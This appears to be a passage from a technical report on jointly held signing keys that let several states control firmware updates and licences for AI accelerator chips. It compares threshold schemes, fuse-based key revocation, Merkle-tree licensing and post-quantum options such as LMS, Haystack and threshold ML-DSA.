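States could adapt ChillDKG's success certificate for refreshing shares. Each holder would keep its old share until it has the certificate for the refresh. If any honest holder has the certificate, all the other honest holders have valid new shares, and that holder can pass the certificate on to them. If no honest holder has it, they all still have their old shares. A dishonest holder can prevent the refresh by refusing to sign, but it can't make the key unusable.

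Theory needed repairs as well. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel proposed attacks on existing proactive schemes, together with modifications that resist them.

### Shares that nobody deleted

All of these protocols require holders to erase their old shares, but none provides a way to check that they have, just as nobody can check that a trusted dealer has deleted the key. If k holders keep their shares from the same period, they can sign with them for as long as chips accept the public key, regardless of what the current group has since agreed.

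Desmedt and Jajodia worked out that at least n − k + 1 holders must delete their old shares, so that at most k − 1 remain, too few to sign. The same number of holders can block a signature. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that number is three.

The danger from old shares grows as members are replaced. If a 3-of-5 group replaces one founder every two years, three founders will have left after six. If all three kept a share from the same quarter, they can approve updates without any current member, even though they no longer have a vote. Raising the threshold does not disable old shares either. After the toy key moved from a 2-of-3 to a 3-of-4 rule, holders 1 and 3 could still sign without anyone else by using their old shares, 5 and 8.

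Backups make it easy to keep an old share by accident. A ministry that erases its signing machine in good faith may still have a backup of last year's share in a safe, and every refresh adds another copy to find and destroy.

### What hardware can show

A hardware security module can make it much harder to secretly copy a share, but only if it creates the share internally, runs the signing and refresh protocols itself, and has no function for exporting the share. An ordinary module that only stores a share loaded into it is not enough, because the owner may have copied the share beforehand.

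Such a module could also sign an attestation that it is running a particular version of its software and has erased its share for a given period. The attestation covers only that module, and it is unreliable if the software has a hidden export function, if the owner has read out the memory with laboratory equipment, or if someone has stolen the key that signs attestations. An erased share could also be restored from an encrypted backup, unless the module has a counter that makes it reject old backups.

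Inspectors could watch a state destroy its module, but that wouldn't prove that no other copy of the share exists. States would also have to agree on whose modules to trust, and the holders they worry about include governments that can compel a manufacturer to add a hidden function. Using modules from several manufacturers would help, since only n − k + 1 of the modules have to erase their shares properly.

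### When a holder leaves on bad terms

If one of five states leaves and keeps its share, the others can either reshare the key and rely on themselves to delete their old shares, or create a new key and replace the root key in every chip. They can reshare only if the number of willing holders meets the threshold k.

| Rule | Holders who must help reshare | Holders who must delete old shares | Can the other four remove one? |
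|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | Yes, even if one of them refuses |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | Yes, if all four agree |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | No |

A high threshold therefore makes old shares less dangerous but gives the departing state more power to prevent its own removal.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, resharing is probably enough when a single state leaves. The departing state's old share is useless without two others from the same period, and if two remaining states were willing to help, the three could have reconstructed the key before it left. The added risk comes from old copies that survive, such as a forgotten backup that a thief finds or that a new government decides to use. The remaining states can limit this risk by destroying their old shares and backups under mutual inspection.

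If three of the five states leave together, they keep enough shares to sign, and the other two can't reshare the key without them. The remaining two would need a new root key, which is possible only if the chip's design provides a way to retire the old one. If retiring it requires a signature from the old key, the three departing states control that step too.

A separate-key policy is better in this respect. Once a chip has installed an update that removes a state's public key from its list, the chip no longer counts that state's signature, even if the state still has its private key.

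## What must the chip store and verify?

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a chip checks either one signature against a shared key or three signatures against separate keys from a list of five. With a shared key, the chip stores and verifies less, but the difference is too small to matter much for firmware updates, and the list lets the states do things that a shared key makes difficult.

### One shared key or a list of five

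A chip that stores a hash of its root key can instead store one hash of a list of keys, so five keys need no more fuses than one. Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, does this. According to its boot-code specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the fuses hold a single 48-byte hash covering up to 36 manufacturer keys, and the list itself arrives with the firmware.

The table is for ECDSA on P-256, a standard elliptic curve with 64-byte public keys and signatures. The times come from Microchip's *Performance*, an undated data sheet for a security module running at 150 MHz.

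| | One shared key | List of five keys |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in fuses | One hash | One hash |
| Sent with each update | 128 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Signature checks | 1, in 3.1 ms | 3, in 9.3 ms |
| Evidence of who signed | Only in the holders' own records | In the signatures |
| A veto for one state | Built into the shares | A condition in the chip's code |
| Change of members | Nothing changes on the chip | Every chip installs a new list |

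Post-quantum signatures are longer. Three ML-DSA-87 signatures, the largest version of a NIST standard, take almost 14 kilobytes and the three matching public keys take nearly 8 more, which is still small compared with a firmware file.

With a list, anyone who has the update can see which three states signed it, which a signature under a shared key hides.

Vetoes are also easier with a list. Suppose holders 1 and 2 must approve every update, along with at least one of the other three. The chip's code can test for this directly. With a shared key, the states could split the private key into three numbers that add up to it, give one each to holders 1 and 2, and give a copy of the third to each of the other three. The toy key, 9, might become 3 + 4 + 2. But the FROST specification covers only plain k-of-n rules, so this variant would need its own analysis. Giving a state two votes is simpler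 than giving it a veto, since it can hold two shares.

The Update Framework, an open-source system for protecting software updates, provides a safe way to change the list of trusted keys. Its root file lists those keys, the number of signatures required and an expiry date. A new root file must meet the signature thresholds of both the old root file and the new one, so the old signers approve the change and the new ones show that their keys work. A device that has missed several changes must go through them in order. If the list changed every quarter, a chip that had spent three years in a warehouse would have to check 12 root files. The chip would also need rollback protection, or its owner could bring back former members by restoring an old list.

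Counting signatures is easy to get wrong. In 2020, the framework's developers fixed a fault in its Python version that counted several signatures from one key as if they came from different signers, so a single key holder could meet any threshold. If the same fault had been in a chip's read-only boot code, nobody could have repaired it. The best technical argument for a shared key at boot is that it moves most of the complexity from the chip to the signing machines, which the states can fix.

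### Vendor and owner signatures

Caliptra already uses separate keys. Its boot code accepts firmware only if both the chip's vendor and its owner have signed it. Each signs twice, once with ECDSA on the larger P-384 curve and once with a post-quantum scheme, either ML-DSA or the hash-based LMS. If any of the four signatures fails, the chip rejects the firmware. With ML-DSA, the four signatures take up about 9.4 kilobytes. They cover only a short header, but the header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains a hash of each firmware file, so the chip needs to check only four signatures however much code there is.

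If the manufacturer kept the vendor's keys and five states shared the owner's, neither side could change the firmware alone. But this would work only if the hash of the owner's key were stored in fuses. The surrounding chip passes that hash to Caliptra at start-up, and if the hash didn't come from fuses, whoever controls the surrounding chip might be able to substitute a different owner. Caliptra's boot measurements include a flag that shows whether the hash came from fuses.

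OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, instead arranges its signers in sequence. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) explains that the read-only code uses the silicon creator's key to check a second stage, which then checks the next one. Joint control would therefore have to include the creator's key, as with the manufacturer's key in Petrie's 2024 design.

OpenTitan can also limit which devices accept a signature. Its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* says that the boot code reads usage constraints, such as the device's identity, from the hardware and includes them in the hash, so firmware signed for one device fails the check on another. States could use this to test an update on a few named chips before approving it for the rest.

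Rival states also have to trust the circuit that does the checking. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible starting points for a flexHEG processor. If two blocs could not agree on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two produced different outputs. Each bloc would then have its own verifier, whether the chip used a shared key or a list. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted.

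### The cost of a check at boot

In the earlier ECDSA example, the public key was 6, the update's hash was 4 and the signature was (8, 7). To check the signature, the chip first inverts the 7, which gives 8 on the 11-hour clock. It multiplies this result separately by the hash and by the signature's first number, which gives 10 and 9 on the same clock. Then it computes 2^10 = 12 and 6^9 = 16, where powers wrap around at 23. Their product, 192, leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, which matches the signature's first number.

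Signing takes one such power and verifying takes two, but a chip can compute the two together in a single pass. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes circuits for signing and verifying on P-192, a smaller curve. The verifier was only 7.5 per cent larger than the signer and 2 per cent slower.

| Algorithm | Platform and year | Cost of one check |
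|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-192 | Dedicated circuit, 130 nm process, 2011 | 1.42 million cycles, 15,747 gates, about 350 bytes of working memory |
| ECDSA, P-256 | Microchip security module, 150 MHz, undated | 3.1 ms |
| ECDSA, P-384 | Microchip security module, 150 MHz, undated | 8.5 ms |
| ML-DSA-44 | RP2040 microcontroller, 125 MHz, 2026 | 44 ms |
| ML-DSA-65 | RP2040 microcontroller, 125 MHz, 2026 | 72 ms |
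| ML-DSA-87 | RP2040 microcontroller, 125 MHz, 2026 | 120 ms |

The ML-DSA times come from *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026), which tested software on a very simple processor, whereas Microchip's module runs ECDSA on hardware built for cryptography. The comparison therefore does not show that ML-DSA is inherently 14 times slower than ECDSA.

For other algorithms, counting the operations gives a rough idea of the cost.

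- **Ed25519 and other Schnorr signatures** need about the same work as ECDSA, without the inversion at the start. In Wenger and Hutter's circuit, an inversion takes about 3 per cent of the running time.
- **RSA** with a 3,072-bit key takes 17 multiplications, but of numbers 12 times as long as those on P-256. This equals about 2,400 multiplications of 256-bit numbers. Wenger and Hutter's formulas need 16 per bit of the key, or about 4,100 on a 256-bit curve, so RSA is probably cheaper to check.
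- **LMS** is almost entirely hashing. With Caliptra's settings, a check runs the hash function's inner step about 450 times. At the hashing speed of Microchip's module, that would take about a quarter of a millisecond, not counting the time to start each hash.
- **SLH-DSA**, another hash-based NIST standard, needs about 2,200 such steps in the version with short signatures that OpenTitan uses, or just over a millisecond at the same speed.
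- **BLS** needs two pairings. Each involves thousands of multiplications of numbers about 381 bits long on the usual curve, so a check costs several times as much as one in ECDSA.

The available hardware can matter more than the algorithm. *To Be, or Not to Be Stateful* (Wagner, Oberhansl and Schink, 2022) compares hash-based checks with hardware-accelerated classical ones and shows how the parameters and the level of acceleration affect speed. OpenTitan has a coprocessor for 256-bit arithmetic, which suits RSA and elliptic curves. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* (Abdulrahman, Oberhansl and colleagues) explains that this coprocessor is awkward for ML-DSA, whose numbers are only 23 bits long, and proposes new instructions for it.

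A server checks its firmware once per startup, and a startup can take minutes. Verifying three ML-DSA-87 signatures would add 0.36 seconds even on the RP2040, so states have no reason to prefer a shared key for firmware on grounds of speed.

### Thousands of verifiers on one chip

Area matters more in Petrie's off-switch design, where every security block has its own verifier. Petrie assumes that a compact ECDSA circuit needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which he rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

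The circuit he cites does less than this calculation requires. Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* describes an 8,958-gate processor that multiplies points on a 163-bit curve, and the paper's abstract does not mention checking signatures. Breaking a key on such a curve takes about 2^81 steps, compared with 2^128 on P-256.

Their complete P-192 verifier, with 15,747 gates, is a better basis for an estimate. Ten thousand copies would need about 630 million transistors, or 0.8 per cent of the chip. P-256 needs more memory, and the verifier used SHA-1, a hash function that researchers have since broken. If a modern version took 20,000 gates, the total would be 1 per cent. Petrie's figure is therefore probably too low by about half, but his conclusion that the blocks would take up little of the chip still holds.

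Storing a list of keys would hardly enlarge the blocks, because each block could use the same circuit three times in a row. On P-192, the three runs take 4.3 million cycles, or 43 milliseconds at 100 MHz, for a licence that lasts half a day.

Replacing keys is harder. Petrie wants to wire the public keys into the circuit so that nobody can misconfigure them after manufacture. He also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a private key is stolen. But every chip made from the same set of production masks gets the same wiring, so a new key requires a change to the masks, and the keys in existing chips cannot change. The holders of a shared private key can still pass it on to a new group without changing the public key, which makes hardwired keys the clearest case for a threshold signature.

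### One signature for two billion licences

A Merkle tree could reduce the states' work on the 2 billion daily licences in Petrie's design to a few signatures a day.

Suppose four blocks need licences. The licensing service hashes each licence to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄, and then h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root. The states sign only the root. The first block receives its licence and the signature, along with h₂ and h₃₄. It hashes its licence, combines the result with h₂ and then with h₃₄, and checks the signature on the root it has computed. Nobody can add a licence afterwards, because that would change the root.

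Each further level doubles the number of licences, so 31 levels are enough for a whole day, since 2^31 is about 2.1 billion. A block would compute one hash for its own licence and 31 more to reach the root, and would receive 31 hashes of 32 bytes, or 992 bytes. At the speed of Microchip's module, the hashing takes about 0.03 milliseconds, or 1 per cent of the time for the signature check. A block that hashed in software would take longer.

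The service must sign more than once a day, because each licence answers a random challenge that the block must produce first. If licences last half a day, the service needs at least two batches a day, each with a billion licences and 30 levels. Hourly batches would need 24 signatures a day, and a chip that had just started might wait up to an hour for its licence. FROST could easily handle either schedule with signers in distant capitals.

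This also reduces the data each chip receives. A thousand separate signatures would take 64 kilobytes. If a chip's thousand licences are next to each other in the tree, its controller can compute the lowest ten levels. In a half-day batch, the chip needs only the other 20 hashes and one signature from outside, about 700 bytes. Each block still has to check all 30 levels itself, because Petrie's design does not trust the controller.

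However, whoever builds the tree decides which chips keep running. That party could leave out one country's chips or add licences for stolen ones, and no one could tell from the root. Each state could rebuild the tree from the challenges, which take up 16 gigabytes for a billion licences, but it would also need to know which chip sent each challenge.

A Merkle tree works equally well with separate keys. Each state would sign the same root with its own key, and the blocks would check three signatures.

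### Which joint signatures do existing chips accept?

To accept a signature, a chip must support its scheme as well as its curve. FROST can run on P-256, which many chips support, but it produces Schnorr signatures, while those chips verify ECDSA signatures. Take the earlier FROST signature, (2, 4), and suppose the update's hash is 4. An ECDSA verifier inverts the signature's second number to get 3, then multiplies 3 by the hash to get 1 and by the signature's first number to get 6. It computes 2^1 = 2 and 6^6 = 12, and their product leaves a remainder of 1. The chip rejects the signature because this remainder does not match the signature's first number, 2.

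| Joint scheme | Who accepts the signature |
|---|---|
| FROST on the Ed25519 curve | Ordinary Ed25519 verifiers, but neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan at boot |
| FROST on P-256 | Only chips with a Schnorr verifier for that curve |
| Threshold ECDSA on P-256 | OpenTitan's elliptic-curve check |
| Threshold ECDSA on P-384 | Caliptra's elliptic-curve check |
| Threshold RSA | Chips that check RSA at boot |
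| Threshold BLS | Only chips with a pairing verifier |

Even a single project may change its signature algorithm between versions. In the first version of the firmware header that OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* describes, the key field holds a 3,072-bit RSA key. The second version fills the same space with a 64-byte P-256 key and 320 bytes of padding. A group that had prepared a threshold RSA key for the first version would have had to generate a new P-256 key for the second.

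The chip may also have to verify a post-quantum signature alongside the elliptic-curve one. The current Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance always requires both, though an earlier version had a fuse setting that let chips skip the post-quantum check. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* reports that OpenTitan's read-only code has included SPHINCS+, the scheme that became SLH-DSA, since the first chips of the Earl Grey design. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan* explains that the developers decided to still require a classical signature when this check is on, partly because the new code was untested. For chips that require both signatures, the states would also need either a joint post-quantum key or separate post-quantum keys and a verifier that counts signatures.

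Less is public about the AI accelerators now in use. The list of H100 protections mentioned earlier doesn't include which signature algorithm the chip checks. Caliptra gives some indication of where the industry is heading, since AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it together in 2022, but its specification doesn't show which accelerators include it or how their makers have configured it. States would have to get the algorithm, key format and revocation rules from the manufacturer before choosing a threshold scheme.

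### How fuses retire a root key

A fuse can change only once, from 0 to 1, so a chip cannot overwrite an old root key with a new one. It can only mark the old key as invalid and switch to a spare. Caliptra has one revocation bit for each key on its list, with 4 bits for elliptic-curve keys, plus 4 for ML-DSA or 32 for LMS. The boot code rejects firmware signed with a key whose bit has been burned.

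OpenTitan stores the keys themselves. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, there are four slots for P-256 keys and four for SLH-DSA keys. The keys and a hash that protects them against alteration take up 464 bytes of one-time programmable memory. Each slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked, but never back. The first slot is for testing, which leaves chips in service with at most three keys of each type, enough for two replacements over a chip's lifetime.

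Longer lists are possible, since each extra key in Caliptra takes up only one more fuse and 48 more bytes in the firmware package. But all the keys must exist before the factory fixes the list. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* points out that a device without network access can therefore use only the replacements its maker prepared in advance. For jointly held keys, the states would have to run distributed key generation once for each slot before production began, then guard the shares of the spare keys for years on different machines from those that hold the current key.

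Spare keys help if someone steals the current one, but not if three of the five states leave together, because those three also hold enough shares to sign with every spare key.

The states must also decide who may burn a revocation bit. OpenTitan leaves the status of its key slots writable in the field, and relies on the second boot stage to lock it so that malicious code in later stages can't disable the keys. Whoever signs the second stage can therefore revoke keys. A thief who stole the current key could sign a second stage that revoked all the spares, leaving the states unable to replace the stolen key. To prevent this, a chip could allow a key to be revoked only while the chip is running firmware signed under a later key on the list.

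Each chip has its own fuses, so chips retire a key at different times. The manufacturer publishes firmware signed with the spare key, and a chip burns the old key's bit when it first runs that firmware. If an owner never installs it, the chip keeps accepting the old key.

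## Which joint signatures would survive a quantum computer?

A large quantum computer would break every joint signature described so far, whatever the threshold. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a computer could quickly compute discrete logarithms, which breaks Schnorr, ECDSA and BLS, and factor large numbers, which breaks RSA. An attacker with one could compute the private key from the public key in a firmware package and sign their own update without stealing any shares. Chips that store only a hash of the public key are no safer, because the package includes the full key.

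### Why root keys have to change first

No quantum computer can yet break the keys in use today. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the largest number a quantum computer has factored without shortcuts is 15, but it also describes a big improvement in quantum algorithms. It says that, even by conservative estimates, quantum computers will break keys in use less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring. That is enough time to replace most software, but not the boot code of chips already in data centres.

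Encrypted messages are at risk today because an attacker can record them and decrypt them years later. A signature forged in 2035 can't affect an update that a chip checked in 2028, but a chip that still trusts the old key in 2035 could accept a forged update. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* calls this threat "trust now, exploit later".

The US National Security Agency (NSA) treats firmware as the most urgent case for quantum-resistant signatures. In *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the agency explains that manufacturers often can't change the algorithm a device uses to check firmware, so the device keeps it for life. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the agency repeated the warning on 2 December 2026 and added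 that buyers who ignore it may have to replace hardware.

### American rules for firmware signatures

The NSA's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, applies to national security systems, which include most Defense Department and intelligence agency systems. It allows three signature schemes for firmware: ML-DSA-87 and the hash-based LMS and XMSS. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) gives the default dates, though some product lines may get their own. The firmware dates below come from the security vendor Encryption Consulting. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) describes the civilian deadlines.

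| Deadline | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Support and prefer quantum-resistant firmware signatures | National security |
| 2027 | Buy only quantum-resistant systems | National security |
| 2030 | Use only quantum-resistant firmware signatures | National security |
| 2031 | Make all systems quantum-resistant | National security |
| End of 2031 | Use quantum-resistant signatures | Most sensitive civilian federal systems |
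| After 2035 | Stop using quantum-vulnerable signatures | All that follow NIST's standards |

None of these rules binds a private data centre or a group of states. But a manufacturer that wants to sell the same accelerator to American national security customers has to build in one of the three approved schemes, so a joint signature would most likely have to match one of them.

NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS, published as SP 800-208, require the signer to create keys and signatures inside a hardware module that cannot export secret key material, according to NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*. This makes backups difficult, and NIST is revising the rule.

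SLH-DSA, the hash-based standard that OpenTitan uses, is slower than LMS but doesn't require the signer to remember which keys it has used. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-230, proposes six versions with shorter signatures and faster checks, for uses such as firmware. NIST took comments until June 2026, and the draft's page lists no final version. Each key could make at most 2^24 signatures (about 16.8 million). Firmware updates would never reach that limit, but a service that signed every licence in Petrie's off-switch design separately would reach it in 12 minutes.

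However, CNSA 2.0 excludes SLH-DSA. Engineers argued about this in the discussion after Moody's *Update on SP 800-208* (2024). Simo Sorce of Red Hat asked why anyone should make LMS easier to use when SLH-DSA doesn't fail if someone restores a backup. Sebastien Riou of PQShield replied that chips have to start quickly, and that LMS with up to 32,768 signatures per key is best for this.

### One-time keys in a tree

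LMS and XMSS use nothing but hash functions. Their basic component is a key that can safely sign only once.

Suppose a signer wants to sign a digit from 0 to 3. It picks two secret random values, A₀ and B₀, and hashes each one three times, which gives two chains, A₀ to A₃ and B₀ to B₃. It publishes the last value of each chain, A₃ and B₃. To sign the digit 2, the signer reveals A₂ and B₁. The chip hashes A₂ once and B₁ twice, and compares the results with A₃ and B₃.

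For any digit, the positions in the two chains add up to 3. An attacker who has A₂ and B₁ can hash A₂ to get A₃, but a signature on the digit 3 also requires B₀, and nobody can reverse the hash to get B₀ from B₁.

If the signer then uses the same key to sign 0, it reveals A₀ and B₃. The attacker now has A₀ and B₁. Hashing each once gives A₁ and B₂, which is a valid signature on 1, a digit the signer never approved.

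Real schemes sign a hash of the update. A 192-bit hash has 48 digits of 4 bits each, and three more digits serve the same purpose as the B chain, so each key has 51 chains of 16 values. The signer creates thousands of these keys and makes them the leaves of a Merkle tree, whose root goes into the public key. Each signature includes the one-time signature and the hashes that connect its key to the root. With 32,768 keys, a group that signed four updates a year would have enough for about 8,000 years.

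An LMS signer must keep an accurate record of which keys it has used, and a crash, a copied virtual machine or a restored backup can leave that record out of date. FROST nonces carry the same risk, but a FROST machine can discard its stored nonces and generate new ones, while an LMS signer has a fixed supply of keys and depends entirely on that record.

### How Haystack splits a one-time key

Holders of a Schnorr key can sign together by adding up results computed from their shares. Hashing doesn't preserve sums, so holders of a hash-based key can't each hash a share and add up the results. *Turning Hash-Based Signatures into Distributed Signatures and Threshold Signatures* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2025) avoids the problem by doing all the hashing of secret values in advance. The three have since submitted a preview of their scheme to NIST under the name Haystack.

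1. A trusted dealer creates the one-time keys and computes every value in every chain. Each key becomes a table of 51 rows and 16 columns, and signing only requires looking up one entry in each row.
2. The dealer gives each holder a short secret key. From this key and a position in the table, the holder can compute a random-looking number, which is its share of that entry. It therefore doesn't have to store the shares.
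3. The dealer publishes a correction for every entry. Combining the correction with the shares of all the signers gives the entry itself. The full set of corrections is the common reference string.

The combining operation is XOR, which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose an entry is 1001 and holders 1, 2 and 4 have the shares 0110, 1100 and 0001. The shares combine to 1011, so the dealer publishes the correction 0010, which turns 1011 into 1001. Without holder 4's share, every value of the entry is equally likely.

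Only the coordinator needs the reference string. *Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) reports that the string's size is between 0.1 and 10 GiB for typical keys, but states could manage with a much smaller one. A tree with 1,024 one-time keys would need 1,024 × 51 × 16 corrections of 24 bytes each, or about 20 megabytes, plus a little data for the random values described below.

Signing takes two round trips.

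1. The coordinator sends the update to the chosen holders.
2. Each holder checks that it has not used the one-time key before. It then returns its share of a random value that the dealer prepared for that key.
3. The coordinator combines these shares with the reference string and sends back the random value. Each holder checks that it is correct.
4. Each holder hashes the random value together with the update. It looks up its share of the right entry in each of the 51 rows and sends these to the coordinator, which combines them into the signature.

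The random value stays secret until all signers have seen the update, so an attacker can't search beforehand for two files with the same hash. Holders who already have the update and know which one-time key to use can skip the first message. If couriers take a day each way, signing then takes three days, the same as FROST without stored commitments.

The chip receives the same values that a single LMS signer would reveal, along with the usual path through the tree. It needs no new code, and nothing it receives shows that several holders signed.

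### Giving every group its own keys

So far, every holder with a share of a one-time key must take part in signing. Kelsey and colleagues show that using Shamir's secret sharing to get a k-of-n rule instead would be unsafe. In a 2-of-3 group, a dishonest holder 3 could use the same one-time key to sign one update with holder 1 and a different update with holder 2. Each honest holder would have used the key only once, but holder 3 would have two signatures from it and could forge a third.

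In Haystack, every possible group of signers has its own block of one-time keys. A rule that requires three of five signers has ten possible groups, so if the tree has 1,024 keys, each group can sign 102 updates. Even if the same three states signed an update every quarter, their keys would last 25 years.

Signing licences in hourly batches would use up the keys much faster. With a tree of 32,768 keys, a group that signed every hour would use up its block in 136 days. With about a million keys, the block would last 12 years, but the reference string would be about 20 gigabytes. Adding more holders leaves fewer keys in each block. Kelsey and colleagues calculate that a 10-of-20 rule would leave each group only five keys out of a million, and they consider Haystack impractical for more than about ten holders.

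Separate blocks also make it simple to give some holders a veto. If holders 1 and 2 must approve every update along with one of the other three, the dealer creates blocks for only three groups: 1-2-3, 1-2-4 and 1-2-5. Since an LMS signature includes the number of its one-time key, anyone who knows how the dealer assigned the blocks can see which group signed.

Sharing makes accidental reuse much less likely. Under a 3-of-5 rule, all three signers would have to forget at the same time that they had used a key. The protection is weaker against dishonest holders, who can reuse a key on purpose. If two of the three signers are dishonest, only the third can prevent reuse, and a single restored backup on its machine could lead to a forgery. Each holder therefore still has to protect its own records.

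Kelsey and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the coordinator and fewer than k holders can forge a signature only by breaking LMS or the function that computes the shares. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses at the start which holders to control. A dishonest coordinator or an altered reference string can prevent a signature, so states should each keep a copy of the string and compare hashes.

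### Removing the dealer

Haystack's dealer knows every one-time key, so states would have the same reasons to distrust it as any other dealer.

*Dealing Haystack* (Muñoz, Agudo and colleagues, 2026) implements the protocol in Java and finds its speed over a network comparable to that of other post-quantum threshold schemes. It also proposes two new ways to set up the protocol. In the lighter one, the dealer can no longer impersonate holders during signing, and an optional proof lets outsiders audit the setup. But the dealer can still forge signatures, so this setup would not satisfy rival states.

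The other version has no dealer, so the holders run the whole setup as a multi-party computation, a protocol that lets them compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. This is slow because they have to compute every hash in the chains jointly. A tree of 1,024 one-time keys requires about 780,000 hashes. An ordinary processor can compute them in about a second, but a joint computation has to process each hash as a circuit with more than 20,000 multiplications of secret bits. The holders would probably need to connect their machines to each other for the setup, as they would to create an RSA key without a dealer. They would run the setup only once for each root key.

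### Does Haystack break the export rule?

Haystack's dealer creates the key and then sends shares of it to other machines, so the scheme doesn't appear to comply with SP 800-208's ban on exporting secret key material.

The planned revision may not change that. As Hamilton Silberg of NIST described it in a reply to Wheeler's *Status of XMSS Test Vectors and support for BC/DR* (2025), the revision would let a signer safely move part of the tree from one module to another. But the receiving module would then have complete one-time keys and could sign with them alone, whereas Haystack splits each key among several holders. NIST was still working on the revision in April 2026, when ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026) announced a talk on NIST's plans. John Kelsey is involved in both the revision and Haystack.

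The version without a dealer fits the rule's purpose better, since each module could create its own secret and never release it. NIST would still have to decide whether several modules that create a key together count as one module.

According to the NSA, the hardware requirement applies to whoever signs, while a product that only verifies LMS signatures, as the chip does, needs a test of its verification code. National security organizations that sign code must use validated hardware, with no waivers, but the rule may not apply to other signers. A group of states could therefore still choose Haystack, although an American agency that held one of the shares might not be allowed to take part.

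### Why ML-DSA is hard to share

ML-DSA is a little like Schnorr. In both, the signer picks a random nonce y, computes a challenge c and responds with z = y + c·s, where s is the private key. But in ML-DSA, y, s and z are long lists of numbers, and the chip accepts z only if every number in it is small.

In Schnorr, the nonce can take any value in the modular range, so it hides the key completely. A small nonce can't hide the key completely. Suppose the key is a single number between −2 and 2, the nonce is between −10 and 10, and c is 1, so the response is the nonce plus the key. A response of 12 can only mean that the nonce was 10 and the key is 2.

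The signer therefore discards any response outside the range −8 to 8 and tries again with a new nonce. Every response inside that range is equally likely whatever the key is, so the ones the signer keeps reveal nothing about the key. The signer discards 4 out of 21 attempts on average.

ML-DSA-87 applies this test to 1,792 numbers and a similar one to another 2,048. Each number passes more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but they all pass in about 26 per cent of attempts. The signer needs 3.9 attempts on average, compared with 4.3 for ML-DSA-44 and 5.1 for ML-DSA-65.

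A lone signer keeps the responses it discards secret. If holders signed as they do in FROST, the coordinator would add up their contributions before anyone could test the total. The coordinator would therefore see totals that failed, and enough of them would reveal the key.

The holders could use multi-party computation to check whether the total passes without revealing anything else about it. Each attempt then takes several exchanges of messages. To avoid waiting for couriers again after every failure, they could run 16 attempts at once, which gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

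Alternatively, each holder could test its own contribution and reveal it only if it passes. An attempt succeeds only if every contribution passes, so if each has a 26 per cent chance, three holders succeed about once in 57 attempts. A better choice of nonces can improve these odds, but each additional signer still lowers them.

This second approach also needs small shares. The numbers in an ML-DSA-87 key lie between −2 and 2, while Shamir's method would produce shares of up to about 8 million. For a 3-of-5 rule, the holders can instead make the key a sum of ten small parts, one for each pair of holders, and give each part to the three holders outside that pair. Any three holders together have all ten parts, but any two lack the part for their pair. A group of 21 with a threshold of 11 would need 352,716 parts, so this works only for small groups.

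### Candidates for threshold ML-DSA

Three teams have sent NIST previews of schemes that produce ML-DSA signatures.

| Scheme | Team members | Includes key generation | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | 6 | Yes | May apply |
| Quorus | 5 | Yes | None declared |
| TALUS | 2 | Yes | May apply |

NIST's list doesn't compare the schemes' speed, message sizes or security assumptions, and the teams may still change their designs. States should look first at how many dishonest holders each scheme can withstand, since one that needs an honest majority would suit a 3-of-5 rule but not a 4-of-5 rule. They should also check what happens when a signing attempt fails and, if the signing machines are offline, how many exchanges are needed after the update is ready.

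Other teams have designed new lattice schemes for joint signing, such as Hermine and Tanuki. A designer who doesn't have to match ML-DSA can avoid the retries, for instance by adding enough random noise to every response to hide the key, though this usually makes signatures longer. But an ML-DSA verifier doesn't accept signatures from either scheme, so a manufacturer would have to put a new verifier into the boot code.

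That is risky while a scheme is still new. In September 2026 another team submitted Kettle, a threshold version of the proposed signature scheme HAWK. Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had disclosed an attack on HAWK, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

### How safe is ML-DSA itself?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on structured lattices, which the ML-DSA signature standard is based on. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the algorithm falls far short of breaking ML-DSA, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At the key sizes in use, it needs much more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*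 (2026) reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-DSA-44, the smallest version.

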